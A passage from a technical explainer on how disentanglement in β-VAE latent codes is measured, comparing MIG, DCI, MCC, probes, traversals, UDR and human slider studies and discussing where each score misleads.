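4. After many batches, assign each dimension to the factor for which it has cast the most votes.
5. On new batches, guess the fixed factor from the lowest-variance dimension alone. The score is the share of correct guesses.

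The repair works for the network that ignored orientation because no dimension's variance drops when orientation is fixed. One of the three dimensions for position and scale has the lowest variance by chance, and the classifier predicts the factor that dimension encodes. It therefore gets every orientation batch wrong, and with four equally frequent factors the score falls from 100% to about 75%.

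The majority vote has no classifier settings to tune, but batch sizes still vary between studies. *Hyperprior Induced Unsupervised Disentanglement of Latent Representations* (2018) uses 800 batches of 200 images for the votes. Locatello and colleagues use 10,000 batches of 64 and first discard any dimension whose variance is below 0.05.

The FactorVAE score is meant to test for one factor per dimension, and Chen and colleagues list it as sensitive to the direction of the axes. But with two factors of equal variance, it detects a rotation only near 45 degrees. If the axes turn by 30 degrees, fixing factor x leaves the first dimension with a quarter of its variance and the second with three quarters, and fixing factor y does the reverse. The dimension with less variance therefore always identifies the fixed factor, so this entangled code scores 100%, as it does on the original metric.

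*Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) also found that a code's score depends on how it mixes the factors. A rotated code scored 0.34 on the FactorVAE metric, about the same as random numbers (0.33), while another entangled code scored 0.83. On the original β-VAE metric, the rotated code scored 0.96 and the other 0.89.

### One-to-one matching and linear probes

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs every factor with a different dimension, choosing the pairing that makes the average correlation as large as possible:

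MCC = (1/K) max_π Σ_k |Corr(v_k, z_π(k))|

Here π(k) is the dimension paired with factor k. A high MCC is supposed to mean that both demands hold, so that dimensions and factors match one to one. The usual version measures linear correlation. A second version uses ranks, so it tolerates a dimension that stretches or squeezes its factor without changing the order of the values.

A linear probe predicts each factor from all the latent dimensions together, and its R² is the share of the factor's variance explained on held-out images. The score measures how well the factor can be predicted linearly, without requiring each dimension to encode only one factor or each factor to be confined to one dimension. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* found that image and speech models with similar probe results can differ substantially in disentanglement, so the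 probe cannot replace the other scores.

The table shows each score for the two faulty codes from the blob example, assuming noise-free codes, unlimited samples, and a tree-based probe for DCI. An aligned code would score 1 in every row.

| Score | What it tests for | Rotated code: x + y and y − x | Packed code: 4x + y and a collapsed dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIG | One dimension per factor | 0 | 1 |
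| SAP | One dimension per factor | 0 | 0.5 |
| DCI completeness | One dimension per factor | 0 | 1 |
| DCI disentanglement | One factor per dimension | 0 | 0 |
| FactorVAE score | One factor per dimension | 0.5 (chance) | 0.5 (chance) |
| MCC | Both | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Linear probe R² | Neither | 1 | 0.5 |

A code in which both dimensions mix both factors equally can still get an MCC of 0.71, which looks respectable. Its score of zero on MIG is also open to dispute. In *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues argue that a good metric should recognise a disentangled code even after its axes have been rotated, because the factors remain separable. That seems right if a later program will use the code, because the program can rotate it back. But a code that needs rotating first is no use to a person who wants to read a single dimension on its own, so the penalty is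 appropriate when measuring interpretability.

### An angle stored in two dimensions

A code that stores an angle as its sine and cosine is disentangled, but the two dimensions carry equal amounts of information about the angle, so MIG is close to zero for that factor.

Carbonneau and colleagues scored a constructed code of this kind, with four angles and eight dimensions. Its MIG was 0.0. With a random forest (a probe that averages many decision trees), its DCI scores were 1.0 for disentanglement, 1.0 for informativeness and 0.7 for completeness. The completeness score matches the formula, which gives 1 − log_8 2 ≈ 0.67 when a factor is split evenly between two of eight dimensions.

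SAP gave the same code 0.6, for a reason unrelated to its quality. If an angle is spread evenly over the full turn, a linear fit on its sine explains about 61% of its variance, while a linear fit on its cosine explains none. Recovering the angle requires both equally, but the SAP score is the gap between the two fits, so it is large even though the cosine is relevant.

Completeness also depends on the probe. When the researchers stored each factor in two identical dimensions, the random forest gave a completeness of 0.7. A lasso, which is a linear probe that pushes unneeded weights to zero, gave 1.0 because it used only one copy. MIG was zero with both two and four copies, since it compares only the top two dimensions.

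Carbonneau and colleagues consider one factor per dimension the more useful requirement in practice. Many properties people care about, such as the lighting in a photograph or the identity of a speaker, combine several simpler ones, so nobody would expect a single number to represent them. But a low MIG for rotation is a valid warning for a user who wants one slider that turns the object.

### Noise, bins and partial mixing

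To estimate mutual information, most software sorts each dimension's values into bins, 20 of them in Locatello and colleagues' study, and counts how often each combination of bins occurs. Carbonneau and colleagues also gradually replaced a perfect code for eight factors with random numbers, and MIG fell quickly because even a little noise moves values into neighbouring bins. A perfect code can lose points even without noise. If a dimension follows its factor exactly but along a strong curve, equal-width bins put most images in the middle few, which lowers the estimated information.

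DCI had the opposite problem. With a lasso probe, it gave pure noise disentanglement and completeness scores above 0.3. The lasso cannot predict anything from noise, but it still assigns a few stray weights, and dividing these by the row and column totals makes the dimensions look specialised. The informativeness score would reveal the failure, which is a reason never to report the other two without it.

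In another test, each of the eight dimensions ended up mixing two neighbouring factors equally. The gap-based scores fell to zero, as they would if every dimension mixed all eight factors. The disentanglement formula gives 1 − log_8 2, again 0.67, for an even mixture of two factors out of eight, so it distinguishes a slightly mixed code from a thoroughly mixed one. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend DCI with a random forest as the best all-round choice, but it is also the slowest of the scores they tested, and the forest needs tuning to prevent overfitting.

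### How far do the scores agree on real models?

The constructed codes are extreme, so two scores could differ on them and still rank trained networks in the same order. Locatello and colleagues compared the scores' rankings of the thousands of models in their study. Most rankings were similar on dSprites and its coloured and *Scream* versions, but only mildly similar on the other datasets. The rankings were closest between the original β-VAE metric and the FactorVAE score, and between MIG and DCI disentanglement.

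The agreement between MIG and DCI disentanglement is surprising because they test for different things. Each score is computed in two steps, first estimating a table of how dimensions relate to factors and then calculating a score from it. Locatello and colleagues applied the second step of each score to the same table. MIG, SAP and DCI completeness then agreed strongly, while DCI disentanglement agreed with them less. So part of the original agreement, and part of the disagreement, came from how each score estimates its table. The trained models also seldom encoded several factors in one dimension while keeping each factor in a single dimension, which is the case where MIG and DCI disentanglement differ most.

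General agreement does not help much with an individual model. Two networks trained on Shapes3D had traversals that looked about equally clean:

| Model | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.33 | 0.94 |

The first network scores twice as high as the second on MIG but lower on DCI disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues thought the second might be better, because one dimension of the first slightly changed an object's shape when the shape should have stayed constant.

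Carbonneau and colleagues found that the scores agreed less when they compared only β-VAEs. They trained 36 models on each of two datasets, Cars3D and SmallNORB, combining six values of β from 0.001 to 100 with six code sizes from 2 to 64 dimensions, then ranked each set of 36 by each score. The rankings often agreed weakly, and some were roughly opposite. Two people tuning β on the same data could therefore choose different models because they used different scores. β and code size varied very widely, so the models probably differed in how much information they kept as well as in how they arranged it, and the scores weigh these two things differently.

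*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* reached a similar conclusion by theoretical analysis. None of the conventional scores it examined is guaranteed to be both high for disentangled codes and low for entangled ones.

### Four properties a score should have

Two scores can also agree and both be wrong. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) studied when this happens by constructing codes directly from known factors, without training a network, so that any error would come from the score. They focused on MCC, DCI disentanglement and a probe's R², after a review of 62 papers on related methods found 25 that used MCC, nine that used R² and two that used DCI.

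The nine constructions cover most of the ways in which a code can relate to its factors:

| Construction | What the dimensions contain |
|---|---|
| Rescaled | One factor each, multiplied by a constant |
| Stretched | One factor each, passed through a smooth one-to-one curve |
| Mixed | Linear mixtures of factors, with as many dimensions as factors |
| Incomplete | Some of the factors, rescaled, with the others missing |
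| Copied | Each factor at least once, with rescaled duplicates |
| Padded | The stretched factors, plus extra dimensions that mix several |
| Enlarged mixture | Linear mixtures of factors, with more dimensions than factors |
| Distributed | Each factor spread over its own group, such as a sine and a cosine |
| Noise | Random numbers unrelated to the factors |

The factors could be independent, correlated, or related by an exact rule. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the last case with an electrical circuit, where voltage equals current times resistance. All three can be measured separately, but any two determine the third.

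They then state four properties that a trustworthy score should have:

1. It depends on the code and not on how strongly the factors happen to be correlated.
2. It is perfect when the code captures every factor that can vary independently, and lower when one is missing.
3. It stays the same when a code of the same quality uses more dimensions than there are factors.
4. It is close to zero for noise.

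None of the scores had all four. They had the fewest problems in the simplest setting, where the factors are independent and there are as many dimensions as factors. Joshi and colleagues consider all three main scores reliable in that setting, provided there are enough samples.

### Correlated factors

MCC lacks the first property. Suppose that two factors have a correlation of ρ, and that the code stores v_1 + 0.5v_2 and 0.5v_1 + v_2. Joshi and colleagues' formula for the correlation between each factor and its matched dimension is

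(1 + 0.5ρ) / √(1.25 + ρ)

MCC rises from 0.89 when the factors are independent to 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9, and it approaches 1 as the correlation does, even though the code always mixes the factors in the same proportions. This happens because a mixture of two nearly identical factors correlates strongly with both. Even a code that stores the sum v_1 + v_2 twice, and so does not separate the factors, has an MCC of 0.97 at a correlation of 0.9.

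DCI disentanglement errs in the other direction. It was lower when factors were correlated, and it fell so close to zero for mixed codes that it could not distinguish them from useless codes. The probe's R² was stable because the probe could always undo the mixing, so R² could not show whether codes were mixed.

Correlated factors can make MCC misleading in observational data. In photographs of faces, for example, age and grey hair tend to go together, so a high MCC against those labels is weak evidence that a code has separated them. dSprites and Shapes3D don't have this problem because they contain every combination of their factors equally often.

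### Missing factors

The paper appears to contradict itself on the second property. Its overview figure's caption says DCI disentanglement remains perfect when nine of ten factors are lost, and a proof in the appendix supports this. But the main text and the plots show DCI disentanglement falling steadily as factors are lost, while MCC stays at 1.0 even when only one dimension is left.

MCC fails here because the study averages only over matched pairs, which leaves out some factors when the code has fewer dimensions than there are factors. Dividing the sum of the correlations by the total number of factors would fix this.

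For DCI, both statements can be true, depending on how the probe measures importance. The proof assumes that when no dimension can predict a missing factor, every importance for that factor is close to zero. The missing factors then have no weight in the average, and disentanglement is 1. But common software for tree-based probes rescales the importances to add up to 1 for each factor, even when the prediction is worthless. The importance for a missing factor is then assigned to unrelated dimensions. If five of ten factors are missing and this importance is spread evenly over the five remaining dimensions, the formula gives a disentanglement of 0.35. This is probably why the plotted score declined. A representation that misses factors should score lower, but here the drop comes from meaningless importances, since each remaining dimension still encodes only one factor.

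The probe's R² was more predictable. With independent factors, it roughly equaled the fraction of factors the code retained, so a code that retained five of ten scored about 0.5. Listing R² separately for each factor would show which ones are missing.

A code can omit a factor without losing information if the remaining factors determine it. When the omitted factor was the cube of a retained one, R² and DCI disentanglement stayed near 1, as they should. When it depended jointly on two others, as voltage does on current and resistance, the probe failed to learn this relationship and the scores fell, even though the code had lost no information.

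### Spare dimensions

A typical β-VAE has ten dimensions for the five varying factors of dSprites, so the third property matters here. Joshi and colleagues made each dimension a linear mixture of five factors and increased the number of dimensions. DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many dimensions as factors to about 0.80 with ten times as many, although every dimension was still a mixture. They do not explain the rise in detail. A likely cause is that a few of the 50 random mixtures happen to consist mostly of one factor, so the probe relies on those few and the importance weighting lets them dominate the average.

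MCC was instead too low when each factor was spread over several dimensions. It fell from about 0.85 with two dimensions per factor to about 0.65 with ten, because it can match only one dimension to each factor. DCI disentanglement correctly stayed near 1. For padded codes, R² fell sharply, even though each factor still had its own dimension.

These distortions are smaller at the sizes common in β-VAE research. With twice as many dimensions as factors, all the scores still ranked the disentangled codes above the entangled ones. The scores can mislead when used to compare models with different numbers of latent dimensions, as in a search that varies this number along with β. The model with the most dimensions could have the highest DCI disentanglement for that reason alone.

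### High scores for noise

Noise should score zero, but MCC looks for the best matches in a table of correlations, and in a small sample some random numbers will correlate with a factor by chance. Joshi and colleagues give an approximate lower bound for the resulting MCC, √(2 ln m / n), where m is the number of dimensions and n the number of samples. The scores they observed were higher still:

| Dimensions divided by samples | Approximate lower bound | Observed MCC for noise |
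|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | about 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | about 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | about 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 0.68 | about 0.95 |

Pure noise had an MCC of 0.83 when the number of dimensions was half the number of samples, and many readers would take that value as strong evidence of a match. Joshi and colleagues attribute the excess over the bound to approximations that are loose for short codes and small samples. DCI disentanglement was moderately inflated in the same conditions. R² stayed near zero because a probe fitted to noise fails on new samples.

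They conclude that the problem depends on the ratio of dimensions to samples, and they call MCC unreliable when the ratio is above about 0.1. Their formula suggests that the absolute number of samples matters more. The bounds in the table are for ten dimensions, so the row for a ratio of 0.5 describes a test with only 20 samples. With 500 dimensions and 1,000 samples, the ratio is the same, but the bound is just 0.11.

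For a β-VAE with ten dimensions and 10,000 labelled images, the bound is 0.02, and chance matches are a minor concern. Locatello and colleagues suggest that 100 labelled images may be enough for choosing among trained models. With 100 images, the bound is 0.21 and the observed MCC for noise was about 0.3, so a difference of a few hundredths between two models would mean very little.

Joshi and colleagues did not test codes from trained networks, encoders that add noise, or factors with separate categories, such as the three shapes in dSprites. Their results show how the scores can fail, but not how often they fail for actual β-VAEs.

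### Scoring a β-VAE in practice

A reasonable evaluation starts with the probe's R² for each factor on held-out images, which shows what information the code contains. DCI disentanglement and completeness then measure how that information is arranged in the code, and MIG makes the results comparable with the many papers that report it. Carbonneau and colleagues advise giving results factor by factor, since an average of 0.7 could mean that every factor is fairly well separated or that most are perfectly separated and one is lost. The underlying table of dimensions and factors is also worth publishing, because it lets readers see whether a low MIG comes from, say, an angle stored in two dimensions.

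Papers should also report how they calculated each score. Chen and colleagues defined MIG for the sampled code, while Locatello and colleagues computed it from the mean code, so two papers can give different MIG values for the same network. The choice of probe and the number of bins can also change a score. Several scores involve random sampling, so Carbonneau and colleagues recommend computing each one repeatedly for the same network and reporting the spread. That spread doesn't include variation between seeds, which requires training more networks to measure.

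Samples should far outnumber dimensions, and every score should be compared with the score of a random code that has the same number of dimensions and samples. If a random code has an MCC of 0.3 on 100 images, a trained model's MCC of 0.4 is only weak evidence that it learned the factors.

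## How can dimensions be tested when the true factors are unknown?

When the generative factors are unknown, the best test of a dimension is whether several imperfect sources of evidence agree about it. Varying the dimension should change the same property in the decoder's output, whichever image it starts from. The encoder's value for the dimension should change with that property in held-out images. Retraining the model from other random seeds should also produce the same dimension. Many papers show only a latent traversal, often from a few chosen images.

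### What a latent traversal cannot show

A traversal shows how the decoder uses a dimension, but the encoder may use it differently. Even if raising one number makes the decoder turn a face from left to right, the encoder may not raise that number when it receives a photograph of a turned face. Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, found that ordinary VAEs do not consistently encode the images that their own decoders generate. When they repeatedly encoded and decoded a coloured digit, the image drifted. *Embrace the Gap* proves that the best encoder's mean inverts the decoder, but only as the decoder's noise goes to zero, and a high β acts like large decoder noise.

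Changing one number can also produce a code unlike that of any real image. Suppose two dimensions store an angle as its cosine and sine, so all the codes lie near a circle of radius 1. An object at 0 degrees has the code (1, 0). Lowering the first number to 0 gives (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which matches no angle, so the decoder has had little or no training there. *CoVAE* (2025) calls this the "prior hole" problem, in which parts of the prior do not decode to realistic data. *On Variational Learning of Controllable Representations for Text without Supervision* (2019) found that these gaps are worse for text than for images.

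The effect of changing a dimension can also depend on the starting image. In *Interactively Assessing Disentanglement in GANs*, Jeong, Liu and Berger (2022) moved three faces along the same "youth" direction in a GAN, another kind of image generator. The first face changed only in age, the second also changed its smile, and the third lost its glasses. The direction would seem to control only age if the first face were the only one tested.

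*Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (2025) set the traversal range to 1.5 times each dimension's smallest and largest values in a batch of 128 images, instead of the usual −3 to 3. A dimension that runs from −4 to 4 in the batch is therefore traversed from −6 to 6, well beyond its value for any image in the batch. The paper also presents "some of the more meaningful traversals" from its models. This selection is openly stated and probably common, but fifty seeds with ten dimensions each produce 500 traversals per starting image, and a few of those may look clean by luck.

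Kim and Mnih consider traversals useful for spotting a model that has failed to disentangle, but unsuitable for comparing methods. A reliable comparison would need traversals from many starting images, seeds and points during training, and judging them would be slow and subjective. A fairer display would draw the starting images at random, show every active dimension and state the range traversed. Jeong and colleagues reduce the subjectivity by running attribute classifiers on each row of images and fitting a straight line to each attribute's scores. The slope gives the direction of change, and R² measures how steady that change is. If the age score rises in 95 of 100 rows while the slope for glasses stays near zero, "age" is a much safer name for the dimension, provided the classifiers can be trusted.

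### Re-encoding the altered images

To check the encoder and decoder together, one can feed the traversed images back into the encoder. Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, turn this into a table. They draw a code z, replace its coordinate j with a fresh random value to get z′, then decode and re-encode both. If h_k is coordinate k after re-encoding, the table entry is

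M_jk = √(½ E[(h_k(z′) − h_k(z))²])

Two independent draws from a standard Gaussian have an average squared difference of 2, so M_jj is 1 when the encoder recovers the change exactly and 0 for a collapsed dimension. The other entries show how changing one dimension affects the others. In the cosine and sine example, the encoder would tend to move an altered code back towards the circle, so changing either dimension would also change the other. This suggests that the pair should be read as one variable.

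Leeb and colleagues applied this to a β-VAE with β = 4 and 24 dimensions, trained on Shapes3D. Dimension 4 correlated with the object's scale, so DCI, a score that requires known factors, linked the two. But when they altered dimension 20, decoded the result and encoded it again, the value of dimension 4 changed, while altering dimension 4 did not change dimension 20. Dimension 20 controlled scale and dimension 4 affected shape, so naming dimension 4 "scale" because of a correlation measured on real images would have been misleading.

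However, re-encoding cannot detect a rotation of the axes. If a code stores the white blob's position on axes turned by 45 degrees, and the encoder and decoder agree perfectly, the encoder recovers each altered number exactly and the table looks ideal. *Learning Disentangled Representations with Latent Variation Predictability* (Zhu, Xu and Tao, 2020) proposes a test with the same limitation. It measures how well a pair of images reveals which latent dimension changed between them. The rotated code would pass because a move towards the top right is easy to tell from a move towards the top left.

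### Held-out images and measured properties

The simplest test of the encoder is to encode held-out images and sort them by their value on one dimension. If the dimension encodes size, the objects should get steadily larger from one end of the list to the other, with no other obvious trend. Looking at random images from each tenth of the list is better than looking only at the two ends, because extreme values may come from a few odd images.

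Many datasets also record a measurable property, such as a patient's age or a galaxy's brightness. Researchers can then calculate how strongly the dimension correlates with that property on held-out images. If the relationship is curved, they can fit a probe that predicts the property from the dimension on some of the images and score it on the rest.

A permutation baseline shows how strong a correlation chance could produce. It shuffles the property's values among the images, which breaks the real link, and recomputes the correlation. If 12 of 999 shuffles give a correlation at least as strong as the real one, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.013. When a dataset has several scans of each patient, the shuffle should keep each patient's values together, and all of a patient's scans should be on the same side of the train-test split.

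Testing many pairs weakens this evidence. Five dimensions and twenty properties make 100 tests, and about five will pass at the 5% level even if no dimension is related to any property. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 99.4%. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests gives a stricter level of 0.05%. With 400 images, this raises the correlation needed from about 0.10 to about 0.17, and it takes at least 1,999 shuffles to reach a p-value that small. Another option is to shuffle all twenty properties together, record the strongest of the 100 correlations each time, and require a real correlation to exceed 95% of those recorded values. This misses fewer real relationships when the properties are correlated, as height and weight are.

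A weak match can still pass the test. With 10,000 images, a correlation of 0.02 passes a single test at the 5% level but explains only 0.04% of the variance. A permutation baseline also can't distinguish between correlated properties. If the larger galaxies in a dataset are also brighter, a dimension that encodes brightness will pass a test for size. Comparing galaxies of similar brightness would help to separate the two, as would a traversal that shows whether the decoder changes brightness or size.

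The latent code can contain a property that correlates only weakly with each single dimension. *Variational views for self-supervised learning in radio astronomy* reports that, in the radio galaxy β-VAE, a standard class of galaxy shape varied gradually across the latent space and was not confined to one dimension. A probe that uses the whole code can detect information spread out like this.

### Which dimensions reappear with another seed?

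Dimension 3 in one training run may correspond to dimension 7 in the next, with its sign reversed, so comparing runs requires matching their dimensions first. One way is to encode the same held-out images with both models, correlate every dimension of one with every dimension of the other, and pair the dimensions that correlate most strongly, ignoring sign. A dimension that has a close match in nine of ten other runs is a better candidate for a name than one that has a match in only two.

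Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, use this kind of agreement to rank whole models. Their method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), works as follows:

1. Train models at several settings, such as different values of β, with many seeds for each setting.
2. For each model, pick a number of others with the same setting but different seeds.
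3. Score how closely the dimensions of each pair match one to one.
4. Give the model the median of its pair scores.

For step 3, a lasso predicts each dimension of one model from all the dimensions of the other. The absolute weights form a table R, where R_ab links dimension a of the first model to dimension b of the second. Dimension a then scores

(max_b R_ab)² / Σ_b R_ab

The dimensions of the second model are scored the same way, along the columns. The pair's score is the average over all active dimensions in both models. A dimension is active if its average KL divergence is above 0.01.

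If each dimension perfectly matches one dimension in the other code and is linked to no others, the score is 1. If two two-dimensional codes differ by a 45-degree rotation, all four weights are about 0.71, and the score is 0.5/1.41, or 0.35. At 30 degrees it is 0.55. Averaged over all angles, two such codes would score 0.66, although they share only the plane they lie in. That average is above 0.4, the level beyond which Duan and colleagues treat scores as high for their ten-dimensional models, so a high score means much less when only a few dimensions are active.

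### Does agreement indicate disentanglement?

UDR assumes that disentangled codes resemble each other and that entangled codes differ from one another. The first assumption relies on Rolínek and colleagues' finding that diagonal noise favours particular axes, so successful runs should differ only in the order and signs of their dimensions. The second assumption has less support. Duan and colleagues cite experiments in which networks trained on the same task learned different internal codes, but acknowledge that there is little theory to explain this.

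They tested UDR on 5,400 of the models that Locatello and colleagues had trained, covering three of the seven datasets. On dSprites and Shapes3D, they compared its rankings with those of four scores that use the true factors:

| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| UDR, same setting only, with the four scores | 0.54 |
| UDR, all settings compared, with the four scores | 0.60 |
| The four scores with one another | 0.67 |

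UDR agrees with the supervised scores almost as well as they agree with each other, which is impressive for a method without labels, although the supervised scores don't agree closely. UDR also works with fewer runs. In a search over β on dSprites, its correlation with the original β-VAE metric was 0.51 with five comparisons per model and 0.61 with 45.

Where UDR and DCI disagreed most, Duan and colleagues looked at traversals and agreed with UDR's scores. They may be right, but this relies on the subjective judgement that a score is supposed to replace. They also checked the main assumption visually, by plotting all ten dimensions, unsorted, for three randomly chosen models of each method and grouping the plots by UDR score. In these plots, the high-scoring models looked alike.

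UDR cannot detect one good model among many bad ones, because the good model has no similar model to match. Scores within one setting tend towards the group's average, so Duan and colleagues recommend comparing across all settings when choosing a single model. UDR also does not penalise a code for missing factors, and it assumes that a single number can represent each factor. For example, two runs could both store an angle as a cosine and sine but measure it from starting points 45 degrees apart. Both codes would be disentangled, but their dimensions would not match one to one.

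*Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022) ranks models by comparing how they change during training, and reports that these rankings correlate well with performance on later tasks. The method still relies on comparisons between runs.

### When a stable dimension is still meaningless

Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time it is run on the same data, but those directions need not match any nameable property. A β-VAE can be stable across seeds for much the same reason. In the earlier example of two factors that change overlapping pixels, the best axes lay 38 degrees away from the factors. Every model that trained well would find those axes, whatever its seed, and UDR would give them all high scores for matching each other, even though their dimensions mix the two factors.

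In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (2021), Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius made small changes to the images in standard datasets that altered how the pixels varied but left the generative factors intact. The leading VAE-based methods then failed to disentangle the factors, while a method not based on VAEs did as well as before. So training runs with different seeds may agree on the original datasets more because of the pixel variance than because of any general ability to find factors.

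A dimension can also be stable because it follows nuisance variation, such as which scanner took each image. Sorting held-out images by the dimension or correlating it with the scanner label may reveal this, but training more runs with different seeds will not. Runs trained on the same images also share any chance patterns in that sample, so training some runs on one half of the data and the rest on the other half is a stricter test.

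Models can also agree closely while capturing little of the data. Duan and colleagues trained β-VAEs on ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs, and the networks captured only the coarsest information even at β = 1. Some runs still had UDR scores above 0.6, and their dimensions were more alike and easier to interpret than those of low-scoring runs.

### The bfVAE tools

Traversals are hard to interpret when the data are tables of numbers. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (Lang, Rahman and Liu, March 2026) offers tests that work for tables as well as images. The paper also introduces bfVAE, a model that combines Burgess and colleagues' capacity target with FactorVAE's penalty on total correlation.

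The first test, FVH-LT, quantifies a latent traversal. It varies one latent dimension, decodes each step and calculates the variance of each output feature across the steps. Averaging these variances over many data items gives a table A with a row for each dimension and a column for each feature. For small steps, each entry is proportional to the squared effect of the dimension on the feature.

The second test, DBSR-LS, examines the encoder. It predicts every dimension of the mean code from the input features with a linear regression that splits the coefficients into a shared part B and a dimension-specific part D. The penalty

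λ_D Σ_j Σ_k |D_kj| + λ_B Σ_j max_k |B_kj|

pushes most coefficients to zero, where k runs over dimensions and j over features. A feature that matters to many dimensions is cheaper to put in B, so D shows what is particular to each one. Because the regression is linear, it can miss curved relationships.

To combine runs, Lang and colleagues split each run's dimensions into a high-KL and a low-KL group, and use the run with the most high-KL dimensions as the reference. They repeatedly match the two dimensions whose rows in A (or D) correlate most strongly until the correlation falls below a threshold, usually 0.5, then pair the remaining dimensions at random. The final table averages ten runs, or five for CelebA. A count of the runs in which each dimension appeared would give more information about stability than this average does.

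A separation index, LSSI, summarises the table in a number from 0 to 1. Its core, with all entries taken as positive, is

Σ_{k<l} Σ_j |A_kj − A_lj| / Σ_{k<l} Σ_j (A_kj + A_lj)

One factor in the index is 1 if no two dimensions affect the same feature and 0 if all dimensions affect every feature equally. Another lowers the index when the dimensions leave many features unaffected, and a third lowers it when one dimension dominates.

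| Data | β-VAE, traversal | bfVAE, traversal | β-VAE, regression | bfVAE, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 15 features | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Synthetic, 100 features | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| White wine | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| 2018 World Cup matches | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Gene activity in tumours | 0.06 | 0.08 | – | – |
| MNIST | 0.05 | 0.18 | – | – |
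| CelebA | 0 | 0.12 | – | – |

On the synthetic tables, which had four and six known factors, bfVAE's traversal test recovered the correct groups of features and assigned none to the spare dimensions. On the wine data, one dimension grouped fixed acidity, citric acid and pH, another varied with chlorides, and a third varied with volatile acidity. On CelebA, Lang and colleagues interpreted separate dimensions as sex, hair, skin tone with lighting, head direction and background. The regression required too much computation to run on CelebA or the gene data.

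The traversal index is less dependable than the tables it is based on. For the β-VAE on the smaller synthetic dataset, it is 0.37 by one test and 0.91 by the other. Lang and colleagues report that the index rises consistently with two scores based on known factors, but on that dataset the model that ranked third of six by the index ranked last on the original β-VAE metric. They also write in the main text that β-VAE had the best traversal index on the wine data, whereas their detailed tables show this for the football data.

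The index has a more basic problem with images, because its features are pixels. Moving a heart and enlarging it change many of the same pixels, so a perfectly disentangled code for dSprites would have heavily overlapping rows and a low score. This overlap probably explains some of the low values on MNIST and CelebA. β-VAE scored zero on CelebA for a different reason. At β = 150, only one dimension counted as informative, so there was no other informative dimension to separate it from.

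The range of the traversals also varied, from one unit either side of the mean code on CelebA to five units on the real tables. If the mean is zero, 40% of the wider range lies beyond ±3, where almost no codes would fall under a standard Gaussian, although a low β can let the codes spread further. Both tests also used the training data. Repeating them on held-out rows would show whether the groups of features persist. Retraining on a copy of the table with each column shuffled separately would show how high the index can get when the features are unrelated.

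## Do people understand the dimensions?

People find the dimensions of disentangled models easier to use and to name than those of entangled models, but the best evidence comes from related models rather than the β-VAE itself. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) gave people one slider per latent dimension and measured how well they could use the sliders to turn one picture into another.

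### Rebuilding a picture with sliders

Each question in the task works as follows:

1. The program takes two codes, usually from held-out data, and decodes both, which gives a starting picture and a target.
2. The participant moves the sliders, and the decoder redraws the picture immediately.
3. A percentage on the screen shows how closely the picture matches the target. The participant solves the question by reaching 90%, or 75% for handwritten digits.
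4. After 30 seconds of active trying (45 for digits), the participant may skip the question.

The program records the share of questions solved, the time taken, the distance the sliders travel and the error summed over the attempt. Participants also rate the difficulty from 1 to 7. The idea is that someone who knows which slider controls size will go straight to it, while someone who doesn't will have to experiment.

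Ross and colleagues used dSprites, MNIST digits, and Sinelines, a dataset they made. Each item in Sinelines is a 64-point curve, the sum of a straight line and a sine wave, so its five factors are slope, intercept, amplitude, frequency and phase. On dSprites and Sinelines, participants worked with three models, each with five dimensions: a plain autoencoder, an ordinary VAE, and a model whose dimensions were the true factors. MNIST has no known factors, so its comparison included InfoGAN, a β-TCVAE with β = 10, and a semi-supervised β-TCVAE. The semi-supervised model received each digit's label during training and had a separate control for choosing the digit.

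Most participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The study of dSprites and Sinelines had 90 of them, split between two datasets and three tasks, so the slider results for each dataset come from only 15 people. Each of those 15 used all three models. The MNIST study had 105 people, 15 for each of seven models. Another 3 students in the first study and 10 in the second worked through the tasks while thinking aloud.

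| Data | Model | Questions solved | Rated difficulty (1–7) | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.15 | 6.9 | 0.14 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.51 | 6.2 | 0.40 |
| dSprites | True factors | 0.75 | 4.2 | 1.00 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.34 | 5.9 | 0.21 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.63 | 4.1 | 0.40 |
| Sinelines | True factors | 0.83 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| MNIST | Autoencoder | 0.38 | 5.6 | – |
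| MNIST | VAE | 0.40 | 5.9 | – |
| MNIST | InfoGAN | 0.51 | 5.7 | – |
| MNIST | β-TCVAE | 0.62 | 5.0 | – |
| MNIST | Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 0.73 | 3.4 | – |

Even when the sliders controlled the true factors, people failed a quarter of the dSprites questions, so 0.75 is a more realistic maximum score for a learned model than 1.

### Which differences are reliable?

Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests, so they lowered the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.00011. At that threshold, people solved significantly more questions with the true factors than with the autoencoder on both dSprites and Sinelines. The VAE fell between the two, but it did not differ significantly from the autoencoder (p = 0.0009 and 0.002) or the true factors (p = 0.003 and 0.006). On dSprites, people also rated the true factors as significantly easier than both other models.

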